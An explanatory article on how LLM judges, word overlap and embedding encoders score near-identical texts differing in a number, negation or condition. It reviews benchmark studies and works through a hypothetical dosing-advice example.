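# How LLM judges score near-identical texts that differ in a number, a negation or a condition

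## Similarity, equivalence and a single changed detail

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or classify texts. It often compares a candidate text with a reference, which the user takes as correct, and returns a verdict on how far the two agree in meaning. Researchers use such judges to grade answers, clean datasets and compare documents, largely because string matching fails when a correct answer uses different wording. In a typical case from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of models that predict events, the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model answers "the FBI". Exact matching would reject this answer, but a language model can easily recognize that it matches the reference.

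Conversely, two texts can share nearly all their wording and still disagree on the one point that matters, such as a dose, a "not" or an "unless". Whether a judge's verdict reflects the disagreement depends on the model, the texts, the instructions and what the user meant by "agree", which may not be obvious.

### What goes in and what comes out

The judge's prompt contains both texts, a task description and often a scoring guide, or rubric. The simplest output is a yes/no verdict. *CorpusQA* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over very large document collections, gives its judge the problem, a model's answer and the correct answer. The judge must print an explanation and then YES or NO, depending on whether the two answers represent "identical values or meaning".

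Other set-ups ask the judge for a number. One task in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has the judge rate the information overlap between reference and prediction from 1 to 5. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, had seven language models score pairs of documents from 0 to 100. A user can turn such a score into a verdict by treating every pair at or above a chosen threshold as equivalent, which is a natural way to detect near-duplicates. The user then has to know why a pair lost points, because a score of 85 could reflect a change of style or a change of dose.

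Suppose the reference is this line of dosing advice:

> Patients over 65 should take 5 mg of the drug once daily unless they have kidney disease.

Now alter it in one place at a time. Write "50 mg" for "5 mg", or "should not take" for "should take", or "only if they have kidney disease" for "unless they have kidney disease". Each altered text forms a minimal pair with the reference, meaning that the two are identical except for one deliberate change. Each change also falls on a critical detail: a value, negation, condition, unit or name whose change alters what the text commits a reader to. (The "should not take" and "only if" versions, as it happens, come to the same instruction. Both withhold the drug from patients without kidney disease, though nothing in their wording advertises the fact.)

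A further candidate changes most of the wording and leaves the advice alone:

> People older than 65 should get a single 5 mg dose of the drug per day, except those with kidney disease.

This meaning-preserving control tests whether a judge rejects harmless rewording. Without it, a judge that answered "different" to everything would get a perfect score.

### Equivalence, similarity and topic

Two texts are equivalent when each is true in exactly the circumstances in which the other is. For dosing advice, that means they give every patient the same instruction. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) defines equivalence the same way, with an explicit "if and only if". Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, say that two sentences mean the same thing if each entails the other. Entailment has a fairly loose sense here. Androutsopoulos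 and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, say that one text entails another when a person who reads and trusts the first would infer that the second is most likely true.

Both directions matter. Delete "5 mg of" from the reference and the shortened text still follows from the original, but nobody can recover the dose from what remains. One-way entailment is what an omission looks like. The "50 mg" version fails in both directions, since neither dose follows from the other. (How far apart two values must lie before they count as different depends on the tolerance that the task allows.)

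Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis also give a stricter, logical version. Write φ₁ and φ₂ for the meanings of the two texts, and B for the background knowledge that all readers share. The texts are paraphrases if and only if

(φ₁ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₂ and (φ₂ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₁,

where ∧ is "and" and ⊨ means that whatever stands on its left guarantees what stands on its right. The B does real work. The control above has "people" where the reference has "patients", and the two match only because readers know that dosing advice addresses people under treatment. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis concede that it can be unclear what belongs in B, so even the strict definition has a soft edge. Still, no sensible background knowledge turns 5 mg into 50.

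Equivalence is also transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This makes it useful for sorting answers into groups, but it also means one error can affect a whole group. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that work with both images and text, asks a small language model whether each answer in a pair entails the other. It links the pair if both replies are yes, then treats every connected set of answers as one group. Under that rule, a single wrong link between a "5 mg" answer and a "50 mg" answer would merge everything attached to either. The prompt also tells the model to "ignore differences in wording or detail level" and to look at the core claim. Applied to the dosing advice, that instruction would arguably allow a judge to treat the milligrams as detail, which is a looser test than entailment even though the prompt uses the word "entails".

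Human labels are often looser too. In the annotated corpus of *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), only 64% of the pairs that annotators called paraphrases were also entailments in both directions. Another 28% were entailments in one direction only, and 8% were not entailments in either direction. By contrast, 94% of the two-way entailments were also labelled paraphrases. *SemEval-2012 Task 6* (Agirre, Cer and colleagues, 2012) reports that the widely used Microsoft Research paraphrase corpus, 5,801 sentence pairs from news sources, did not require complete equivalence either. A judge can therefore agree closely with human "paraphrase" labels and still miss differences in detail.

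Semantic similarity is a graded measure of closeness in meaning rather than a yes/no judgement, and it can be high for texts that contradict each other. Agirre and colleagues illustrate the grading with single words. A vehicle and a car are more similar than a wave and a car, even though not every vehicle is a car.

Sharing a topic is a weaker relation still. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) point out in *SemEval-2017 Task 1* that "night" and "day" are highly related but not particularly similar. All three altered dosing texts share the reference's topic completely, because they have to discuss the same drug and the same patients to contradict its advice.

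### How word overlap ranks the four candidates

Word-overlap F1 is an older measure that makes the difficulty easy to see. It combines the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate, and it simplifies to

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in candidate + words in reference).

The reference has 17 words. The calculation is 2 × 16 ÷ (17 + 17) = 0.94 for the "50 mg" text and 2 × 9 ÷ (21 + 17) = 0.47 for the control.

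| Candidate | Words | Shared with reference | F1 | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "50 mg" | 17 | 16 | 0.94 | No |
| "should not take" | 18 | 17 | 0.97 | No |
| "only if they have kidney disease" | 18 | 16 | 0.91 | No |
| "People older than 65 should get…" | 21 | 9 | 0.47 | Yes |

Overlap ranks all three wrong texts above the control, which is the correct one. The text with the inserted "not" scores highest because it keeps every word of the reference and loses points only for one extra word. Any threshold low enough to accept the control also accepts all three wrong texts. The exact way of computing overlap also matters little. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset that scores answers with this kind of F1, ignores punctuation and articles. Dropping "a" and "the" lowers the control's score from 0.47 to 0.46 and doesn't change the other three.

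An LLM judge does not compute this formula. How far its scores follow shared wording anyway is a matter for experiment.

### What a high score means on the STS scale

The best-known rubric for similarity comes from Semantic Textual Similarity (STS), a task that ran annually from 2012 at SemEval, a series of shared tests for language-processing systems. Human raters place each pair of sentences on a scale from 0 to 5. Cer and colleagues give these levels and examples:

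| Level | Meaning | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Completely equivalent | "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" |
| 4 | Mostly equivalent; some unimportant details differ | "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game" |
| 3 | Roughly equivalent; some important information differs or is missing | "John said he is considered a witness but not a suspect" and "'He is not a suspect anymore.' John said" |
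| 2 | Not equivalent, but some details in common | "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" |
| 1 | Not equivalent, but on the same topic | "The woman is playing the violin" and "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" |
| 0 | Completely dissimilar | "The black dog is running through the snow" and "A race car driver is driving his car through the mud" |

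Only level 5 means that two sentences are equivalent. Level 4 lets unimportant details differ, so someone has to decide which details are unimportant. An older example on SemEval's *Semantic Textual Similarity for English* page places at level 4 a sentence in which troops "attempted to invade Kabul" and another in which the US army "invaded Kabul", even though many readers would consider it important whether the invasion succeeded.

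The "50 mg" text fits level 3 of the scale well, because the dose is important information and it differs. A tenfold overdose would then score 3 out of 5 and be labelled "roughly equivalent". People gave a similar pair the same score. Cer and colleagues list a girl in water "without goggles or a swimming cap" against a girl in water with both, and the average human score was 3.0. Four of the five leading systems that year scored the pair between 4.0 and 4.8, and the fifth scored it 0.1. Those systems predate LLM judges and are poor evidence about current ones. The human score is more useful here because it shows that people following the rubric scored a pair with a reversed fact in the upper half of the scale.

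The 0–100 rubric of Aksoy and colleagues leaves similar room. Its 51–75 band covers documents whose similarities outweigh their differences but which still differ in nontrivial ways, and a judge could defensibly put the "50 mg" text there. A score of 70 would then be correct under the rubric. The mistake comes afterwards, if somebody reads 70 as "same advice". (Changing the rubric also moves the scores themselves.)

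### A cut-off at 0.80 and two kinds of error

A judge asked to decide whether two texts are equivalent can wrongly accept them although a critical detail differs (a false acceptance) or call them different although they mean the same thing (a false alarm).

| | The texts mean the same | A critical detail differs |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: equivalent** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Judge: different** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

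In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) study guard models, which check the output of other language models for safety. They needed sets of paraphrases to test and train these models, and used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, as the judge to filter them. They prompted it to answer yes or no on whether two sentences express the same meaning, with a warning about negations and the closing words "Be strict."

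To validate the judge, Pinneri and Louizos ran it on 1,379 STS sentence pairs with human scores. They rescaled the human scores to run from 0 to 1 and counted a pair as truly equivalent if it scored at least 0.80, which corresponds to level 4. The judge itself only answers yes or no.

By that standard, the judge wrongly accepted 108 pairs and wrongly rejected 145. Its precision was 64.12%, so more than a third of the pairs it accepted were below level 4. Its recall was 57.10%, meaning it accepted that share of the pairs at level 4 or better. Its accuracy was 81.65%, but always answering "no" would have scored about 75%, because 1,041 of the pairs were below the cut-off. At this cut-off, precision passed 90% only when Pinneri and Louizos also required the model to give its "yes" a probability of at least 0.98. Their percentages imply that this left 24 accepted pairs.

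These counts come from one small model, and they do not exactly match the table's definitions of false acceptances and false alarms. Level 4 allows differences in detail, so a judge told to be strict may be right to reject such a pair, but the rejection is still counted as a false alarm. The counts also depend heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.50 instead of 0.80, the same answers give 8 wrong acceptances and 479 wrong rejections.

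### Where the errors do harm

In answer grading, a false acceptance credits a wrong answer and a false alarm rejects a right one. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the judge's verdicts become the correctness labels for all the later calibration and probing experiments, so a wrong verdict mislabels the studied model's answer in those experiments too. The paper describes LLM judges as reliably recognizing equivalence, but its example is a list of ways to write "FBI", which is relevant to false alarms and provides little evidence about how judges handle two answers that differ by one digit.

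Pinneri and Louizos train guard models to give the same safety score to every text in a set of paraphrases. When filtering these sets, they treat accepting a false paraphrase as a worse error than rejecting a true one, because a false acceptance trains the model to ignore a real difference, while a false rejection only shrinks the dataset. Such differences are easy to miss, even in their own examples. One lists "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", although the rewording lets authorized people in.

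A single changed word can do the most harm in clinical and legal documents. Aksoy and colleagues point to dosage instructions, where a minor revision can change what happens to a patient, and to contracts, where "and" in place of "or" can change what the parties owe each other. They cite *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), in which a missing comma made a conjunction ambiguous and led to a multi-million-dollar settlement. That case did not involve an LLM judge, and the documents that Aksoy and colleagues tested came from Wikipedia, so the danger in clinics and law offices is a plausible inference from how such texts work. If a hospital used a judge to compare a revised leaflet with the approved text, a false alarm would mean a second reading for a pharmacist, while a false acceptance could send out a leaflet with the wrong dose.

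## How shared wording raises the score

Many systems compare texts with a text encoder instead of an LLM judge. The encoder is a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector, or embedding), and the system then measures how close two vectors lie. Encoders use so little compute that they can search very large collections, and the way they work makes it fairly easy to see why a near-copy with the wrong dose can score above a correct paraphrase. LLM judges work differently, so this explanation only partly applies to them.

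### From shared words to a high cosine

An encoder first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Its layers then adjust every vector in light of the surrounding tokens. Many encoders finish by averaging the token vectors into one vector for the whole text, a step called pooling. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two text vectors u and v:

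cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose a toy encoder gives every word in the dosing advice a vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The reference and the "50 mg" text share 16 of their 17 words, so their cosine is 16 ÷ 17 = 0.94. Real encoders also place related words close together. If "5" and "50" have a cosine of 0.8, the score rises to (16 + 0.8) ÷ 17 = 0.99. The reworded control also gains from related words. If "patients" and "people", "unless" and "except", and six more such pairs each have a cosine of 0.8, the control scores (9 + 8 × 0.8) ÷ √(17 × 21) = 0.82, still well below the text with the tenfold overdose.

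Context could in principle close the gap, because changing "5" to "50" can also shift the vectors of "mg", "drug" and every other word. In the toy example, though, the average cosine between the vectors of the 16 shared words and their counterparts would have to fall to about 0.82. Nearly all of each word's context is the same in both texts, so the vectors are unlikely to move that far apart unless training has made the encoder unusually sensitive to doses.

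Training usually gives it little reason to be. (Training matters all the more because some encoders skip the averaging and take the vector of the final token instead.) Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, a study of how encoders search for maths problems, use a common training objective called a contrastive loss. For a text a, its paraphrase p and all the candidate texts d in the same training batch, including p, the loss is

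−log [ exp(20 cos(a, p)) ÷ Σ exp(20 cos(a, d)) ].

The loss is small when the paraphrase lies much closer to a than the other candidates do. If the paraphrase has a cosine of 0.80 and 255 texts on unrelated subjects have 0.30 each, the loss is about 0.01. The model can reach that loss just by telling topics apart, and it then has almost nothing left to learn from this example. Adding a single near-miss with a cosine of 0.95 raises the loss to about 3. A random batch will seldom contain a near-miss, so unless someone adds such "hard negatives" deliberately, training mostly rewards closeness of topic.

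### PAWS and HANS

Researchers documented this weakness before LLM judges were common. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built 108,463 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They made some pairs by swapping words within a sentence, using a language model to keep the result fluent, and others by translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged each candidate pair.

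BERT, a leading language model of the time, was trained on question pairs from the website Quora. It then scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs but 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Only about 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that answered "paraphrase" every time would have done about as well. That answer was usually right for pairs with identical words in the training data, 80% of which were paraphrases. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's score on PAWS rose to 85.0%, and its score on the ordinary pairs did not fall.

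The same extra data helped much less when Zhang and colleagues trained two simple encoders on it. Unlike BERT, which read both sentences together, these encoders turned each sentence into a vector separately and accepted a pair when the cosine exceeded 0.5. The encoder built from single words and adjacent word pairs rose from 29.0% to 30.0%, and the one that read the words in sequence rose from 34.8% to 57.6%.

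Shared wording can also mislead a model that reads both texts together. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) trained four models, including BERT, on a standard inference dataset to decide whether one sentence entails another. They then tested the models on HANS, which includes pairs like "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the second sentence takes all its content words from the first but does not follow from it. When word overlap suggested the wrong answer, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs where only the subject and object were swapped.

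Here too, the training data had far more examples that supported the shortcut (2,158) than examples that went against it (261). McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same BERT model did well on grammar tests, so it probably had the information to tell who paid whom but had not learned to use it for this task. These models are small and old by current standards, so their scores don't show how often a current judge fails. They do show that a model can be given both texts and still rely on the words they share.

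### A maths problem in heavy disguise

*MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026), a search benchmark, compares wrong near-copies with correct rewordings on a much larger scale. It uses 15,000 olympiad problems as queries and tests how well embedding models find an equivalent problem among 117,088 documents. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the equivalents at three levels of disguise, along with near-misses that change the problem.

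One query is to find all positive integers n such that, for every divisor d of n, either d + 1 divides n or d + 1 is prime. The hard-tier equivalent describes a theatre manager who arranges n seats into grids and lengthens the rows by one. The near-miss keeps nearly all of the query's wording but changes a few symbols, for example by requiring d² to divide n + 1.

The main measure is recall at rank 1, the share of queries for which the right document comes first. Wen and colleagues tested seven embedding models on the hard tier, and none scored above 0.01%, or one or two queries in 15,000. Habibullah and colleagues tried other public models, including some built for mathematics and reasoning, and none of those scored above 0.01% either.

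That figure makes the encoders look slightly worse than they are. The collection also holds the easy and medium rewordings of each problem, which the hard tier counts as wrong answers, so even an encoder that recognized equivalence perfectly could fail to rank the disguised version first. Comparing the disguised version only with the near-misses avoids this problem, but Qwen3-Embedding-4B still ranked it above all of them for only 11 of 14,993 queries. The encoders do detect some relation between a problem and its disguised version. Google's gemini-embedding-001 placed the disguised version in the top ten for 53.67% of queries, though it ranked the near-misses higher.

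Habibullah and colleagues argue that the near-zero scores follow from the design, because any encoder that relies on surface wording will rank a slightly edited text above a heavily reworded one. I think this is a valid criticism of using the tier to measure mathematical skill.

 It also makes the tier a clear demonstration of what surface wording does to a cosine.

A cleaner test used no LLM-written text. A computer algebra program rewrote formulas in 1,107 problems by renaming variables or rearranging terms, and checked that each result was equivalent. It also created near-misses through small edits, such as changing a constant or exponent, and kept only those that a numerical counterexample proved were different from the original. The off-the-shelf encoder Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B tended to rank the wrong texts higher, and it put the equivalent version first for only 10.93% of the problems.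 Each problem had about 1.9 near-misses, so picking at random among its own versions would have succeeded more than a third of the time.

Plain word overlap does not explain the encoder's preference for the near-misses. BM25, a classic formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, got 73.8% on the same test.

Further training helped, roughly as expected from the loss function. The small Qwen encoder scored 42.40% after training on LLM-written restatements alone, and 65.42% with algebra-checked near-misses added as hard negatives, although the same software had produced the near-misses for both training and test. At least in this experiment, the encoder also became worse at recognising harmless changes of wording. On a separate test of finding the same problem printed in another language, its score fell from 93.81% to 78.02%.

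### Two judges and 6,414 paraphrases

LLM judges also helped build these benchmarks. Wen and colleagues kept a generated pair only if Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 agreed on it. Habibullah and colleagues followed a similar procedure with other models, and their records show how much the choice of judge can matter. Qwen3-32B wrote 6,414 candidate paraphrases of maths problems and then judged them. Mistral-Small-24B, from a different company, judged the same candidates with the same prompt.

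| | Mistral accepts | Mistral does not accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen accepts** | 5,398 | 747 | 6,145 |
| **Qwen does not accept** | 124 | 145 | 269 |
| **Total** | 5,522 | 892 | 6,414 |

The judges agreed on 86.4% of the candidates, which sounds reassuring. But two judges who accepted at these rates and ignored the content entirely would agree on 83.1%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges actually fill:

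κ = (0.8642 − 0.8307) ÷ (1 − 0.8307) = 0.198

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Mistral accepted 124 (46%) of the 269 paraphrases that Qwen rejected.

Nobody labelled all the candidates by hand, so the counts cannot show which judge was right. Formatting may also explain some of the disagreement. The program that collected the verdicts could not read 1,110 of those Mistral gave on these candidates and their near-misses, and Habibullah and colleagues counted those as refusals. Even so, a high acceptance rate from one judge is weak evidence that the accepted texts are equivalent, particularly when that judge also wrote them.

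### When one model reads both texts

A generative LLM judge reads both texts in one prompt, and its attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, can compare "50" directly with "5". The averaging argument therefore does not apply to it, because it does not have to compress each text into a single vector. Shared wording might still influence its verdict, as it did with BERT, and two studies from 2026 are relevant here.

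Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine models of roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters choose between a human-written summary and one written by an LLM. The judges also saw the original article, and they compared each pair in both orders. The study covers 562 articles, 6,744 LLM summaries and more than 94,000 judgments. The researchers calculated overlap by averaging four standard measures of the words and short phrases that an LLM summary shares with the human one.

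All but the smallest judge favored the LLM summary more as overlap fell. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge, for instance, chose the LLM summary less than 25% of the time once overlap exceeded 0.5. At high overlap, the judges more often changed their choice when the order of the summaries changed, picking whichever came first or whichever came last.

This finding doesn't show that overlap raises the score, because the judges picked a winner and never rated how well the summaries agreed. Their inconsistency at high overlap could mean that they missed real differences or that the summaries were about equally good. Some of the high-overlap summaries also came from a separate prompt, which told models to rephrase the human summary and keep its long phrases. Overlap therefore varied with how the summaries were made, so the result is a correlation.

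In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the wording themselves, which gives better evidence of cause. They asked four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to rate how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. The models rated 45–67% of the unaltered passages higher than human assessors had, and 5–12% lower. The researchers then added one sentence to the start of passages that both the humans and the models had rated irrelevant.

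For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered the question without using its words, by stating that "orange cyprinids" increase in size. Another used "goldfish" and "grow" in a meaningless remark about word grouping. The last version was the query itself.

The meaningless remark raised some ratings. Gemma-3-4B rated passages containing it about as highly as those containing the real answer, while Qwen-3-8B mostly stayed at 0. The bare query had a stronger effect. Gemma gave most of the irrelevant passages containing it the top rating, though Mistral-7B and Qwen were affected relatively little. Passages with the real answer usually got a 1 or 2, which is arguably fair for an off-topic passage with one useful sentence. Yu and colleagues plot these shifts as distributions, so there is no single effect size to quote.

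So adding a query's words can raise a relevance rating, at least with some small judges. Neither study shows whether shared wording makes a judge miss a changed value, because neither isolates a changed critical detail. The summaries in the first differ in many ways at once, and in the second, judges rate whether a passage answers a query, which is a looser relation than agreement between two texts. Both studies also rely on the judges' outputs and don't trace attention or internal activations, which might reveal whether a judge that accepts "50 mg" had compared the doses at all.

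A more direct test would be to put the same wrong dose, "50 mg", into both the near-copy of the dosing advice and the reworded control, then ask the judge about each. If it accepts the near-copy more often across many such pairs, shared wording is probably part of the cause. If it accepts both equally often, the problem is how it handles doses.

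## Changed numbers, units and dates

To recognise that "50 mg" contradicts "5 mg", a judge has to find both doses, express them in the same notation and unit, confirm that they apply to the same patients, and decide whether the difference matters. A fixed program needs explicit code for each step. An LLM judge may write out the steps or go straight to a verdict. Either way, a mistake at any step can make the verdict wrong.

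### Five steps and an error at each

| Step | Reference | Candidate | Correct verdict | How to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the values | Patients over 65 take 5 mg | Patients over 65 take 50 mg | Different | Compare 65 with 65 and stop |
| Normalise the notation | 1,000 | 1000 | Same | Read the comma as a decimal point |
| Convert the units | 5 mg | 0.005 g | Same | Compare 5 with 0.005 |
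| Convert the units | up 5% | up 5 percentage points | Different | Compare 5 with 5 |
| Match values to subjects | Adults take 10 mg and children take 5 mg | Adults take 5 mg and children take 10 mg | Different | Check only that 5 and 10 both appear |
| Apply a tolerance | 8,282 volunteers | 8,333 volunteers | Depends on the task | Leave the limit unstated |

Researchers differ on whether to count different notations for the same number as the same answer. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses different grading rules for two maths datasets. For one, a program parses the answers as numbers, so 64, 64.0 and 64.00 are the same answer. For the other, it tidies the formatting and then mostly compares strings, so the fraction 1/2 and the decimal 0.5 count as different. The paper acknowledges that this may mislabel equivalent answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) instructs its LLM grader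 to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese finance exams, requires its judge to accept the same value in Japanese or Arabic numerals and to ignore digit commas and character width.

Dates have a similar problem that cleaning up the text can't fix. "3/4/2026" means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States, so a judge needs information about where the text comes from.

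A judge has to notice that two units differ before it can convert them. It also has to know what a percentage refers to. If 20% of patients report a side effect, a rise of 5% brings the figure to 21%, while a rise of 5 percentage points brings it to 25%. Grading prompts can also cause errors. The one in *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) allows credit only for answers with the "same units", so a judge that took it literally would reject 0.005 g as a match for 5 mg. The *JFinBench* prompt tells the judge to ignore whether an answer includes a unit in brackets. That is sensible when the exam question fixes the unit, but not for a dosing leaflet, which is unsafe if it gives the dose only as "5".

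The swapped doses for adults and children are the hardest case for any method that compares only the numbers. Both versions contain the same words and values, so their word-overlap F1 is 1.00. Exam formats can avoid this problem by numbering the blanks, but ordinary prose has no such labels. *JFinBench* uses the blanks' numbers to show which values belong together, and its judge marks an answer wrong if any blank fails to match.

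### Absolute and relative tolerance

Once the values are in the same unit, call the reference value r and the candidate value c. An absolute tolerance a accepts the candidate when

|c − r| ≤ a,

and a relative tolerance p accepts it when

|c − r| ≤ p × |r|.

An absolute tolerance is only meaningful with a unit. Suppose a program accepts differences of up to 0.1 and compares a dose of 50 mg with a reference of 5 mg. It rejects the pair if the values are in milligrams, where the difference is 45, but accepts the same tenfold overdose in grams, where the difference is 0.045. A relative tolerance avoids this because the difference is 900% of the reference in either unit.

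But a relative tolerance grows with the reference value, so it can also let errors through. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four rule-based programs for checking maths answers, one of which used a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%. Given answers that were off by exactly one, that program rejected all 1,081 with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more. Its average false-acceptance rate of 16% would hide that pattern. The other three programs rejected every off-by-one answer.

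A relative tolerance is too loose for years. A tolerance of 1% around 2026 accepts any year from 2006 to 2046. Dates need an absolute tolerance in days or years, which should usually be zero for a birthday or a contract deadline.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revises a benchmark of short factual questions whose original grading prompt required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. It replaces that rule with a tolerance for each question, written into the reference answer as a range. Small counts, identifiers and mathematical constants have to match exactly. Medium-sized quantities, roughly 51 to 10,000, get a margin of about 1%, and larger ones get about 5%.

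For a question about the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, the reference became 8,282 with an acceptable range of 8,199 to 8,365, which changed the grade for an answer of 8,333 from incorrect to correct. Another question is how long P. N. Bhagwati was Chief Justice of India. The reference is 1 year and 161 days, and the model answered 1 year and 162 days. A margin of one day is reasonable because the dates in the model's answer, July 12, 1985 to December 20, 1986, give 1 year and either 161 or 162 days, depending on whether the last day counts.

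Some ranges are harder to defend. One question asks for the *exact* number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference is 2,111,578, but the range starts at 2,006,000, so an answer more than 105,000 too low would pass. The ranges also affect the headline results. When Haas and colleagues added them, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

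### GPT-5 on 70,431 exam answers

LLM judges do very well at comparing one short answer with another. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) tested many models on maths problems from South Korea's college entrance exam and used GPT-5 to grade the answers. GPT-5 saw each full response but had to decide only whether the final answer equalled the reference.

To check GPT-5 as a judge, Park and colleagues used the 227 problems with whole-number answers, which a program can compare exactly. The models had produced 95,072 responses to these problems, and the program found a final answer in 70,431 of them. GPT-5 agreed with the program on 99.31% of those. It accepted an answer that the program rejected in 351 cases, and did the reverse in 132.

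Most of the 483 disagreements were probably errors by the program. When a response put its answer in a box or consisted only of the answer, the program and GPT-5 disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 responses. The other 463 disagreements were on responses where the program had to guess which number was the answer, for example by taking one from the last line. Park and colleagues report that the program typically picked up an intermediate result, while GPT-5 found the stated answer. The LLM judge was better here at finding the answer, although both could compare two integers.

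The 351 lenient verdicts make up 0.50% of all the responses checked. The rate of false acceptances among wrong answers would be about 1% if half the responses were wrong. The audit leaves out responses in which the program found no answer, and the 112 problems in the main test set whose answers aren't whole numbers. Their answers include fractions and algebraic expressions, for which the judge's flexibility matters most.

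### Rule-based and model-based answer checkers

Other studies of maths grading have found less encouraging results for LLM judges. Many come from reinforcement learning, where a model is trained using the verdict of a checker, called a verifier, as its reward. A rule-based verifier is a deterministic check, and a model-based verifier is an LLM judge or a model trained specially for grading.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and found that the two types tend to make opposite errors:

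| Checker | Test | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% |
| LLM verifier | MATH-500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | Calibration sets with corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The LLM verifier accepted a third of the wrong answers, but the reward model's results show that not every model-based checker is lenient. MATH answers include expressions and sets as well as plain numbers, so these results don't contradict the GPT-5 result on whole numbers. A different judge on a different task could easily produce different results.

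Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared the two types of checker on answers to problems from four maths datasets. They took their labels from GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human graders on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93). More than 99% of the answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but these checkers also rejected about 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. Huang and colleagues give "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as an example of equivalent answers that are hard for such rules to match.

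They then gave language models the answers that one rule-based checker had not accepted. These are harder cases because the checker had already accepted the easy matches. About 16% of the answers that Qwen2.5-7B accepted were wrong, and it rejected 49% of the correct ones. For the best model trained for grading, those figures were 10% and 14%. Using the rules first and a model only for the remaining answers recovered about 3% of the correct answers while keeping precision above 98%.

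Many false alarms from rule-based checkers have little to do with mathematics. Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their value, and the four programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one program, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so a full stop after the number could be enough to get a correct answer marked wrong. Another rejected about a quarter of the rewrites that tested fractions against decimals. These errors are fairly easy to fix.

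The lenient errors of LLM judges are harder to predict. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compares several rule-based checkers with OpenAI's o3 on individual examples. One strict program rejected a correct list of four number pairs because the response put each pair in its own box, while o3 accepted it. But o3 also gave credit for sets of answers that were only partly correct. Its leniency about formatting seems to have extended to missing content.

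For plain numbers, the extra flexibility of a model-based judge over a rule-based checker may not help much. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models on problems with mostly numerical or simple answers and got similar results with rule-based and model-based rewards. The choice mattered much more when the answers were complex mathematical objects. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the trained models' performance rather than the judges' verdicts, but it fits the pattern in the other studies.

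### A number inside a paragraph

An exam grader knows that the whole verdict depends on one value. The Korean test also left out most of the other steps, because the answer had to match a single reference integer exactly. GPT-5 had to find the final answer in a response that could be very long, but the answer is normally clearly marked in a solution.

In a paragraph of dosing advice, nothing marks which number matters. The judge has to pair each number with its counterpart in the other text, 5 mg with 50 mg and 65 with 65, and a full leaflet might contain dozens of such pairs, some in different units or in a different order. If the prompt asks for overall similarity, the dose is also only part of what the judge scores. An accuracy of 99.31% on isolated answers is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model would catch a wrong dose in a leaflet.

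*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) came closer to this situation by damaging longer responses and asking a judge to choose between the original and the damaged version. One of the five kinds of damage changed the numbers by random amounts. The others cut the response short, shuffled its sentences, removed names, or repeated sentences. KC tested one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and showed it every pair in both orders. The test used ten original responses in each of four languages and applied each kind of damage at two severity settings, 0.3 and 0.6.

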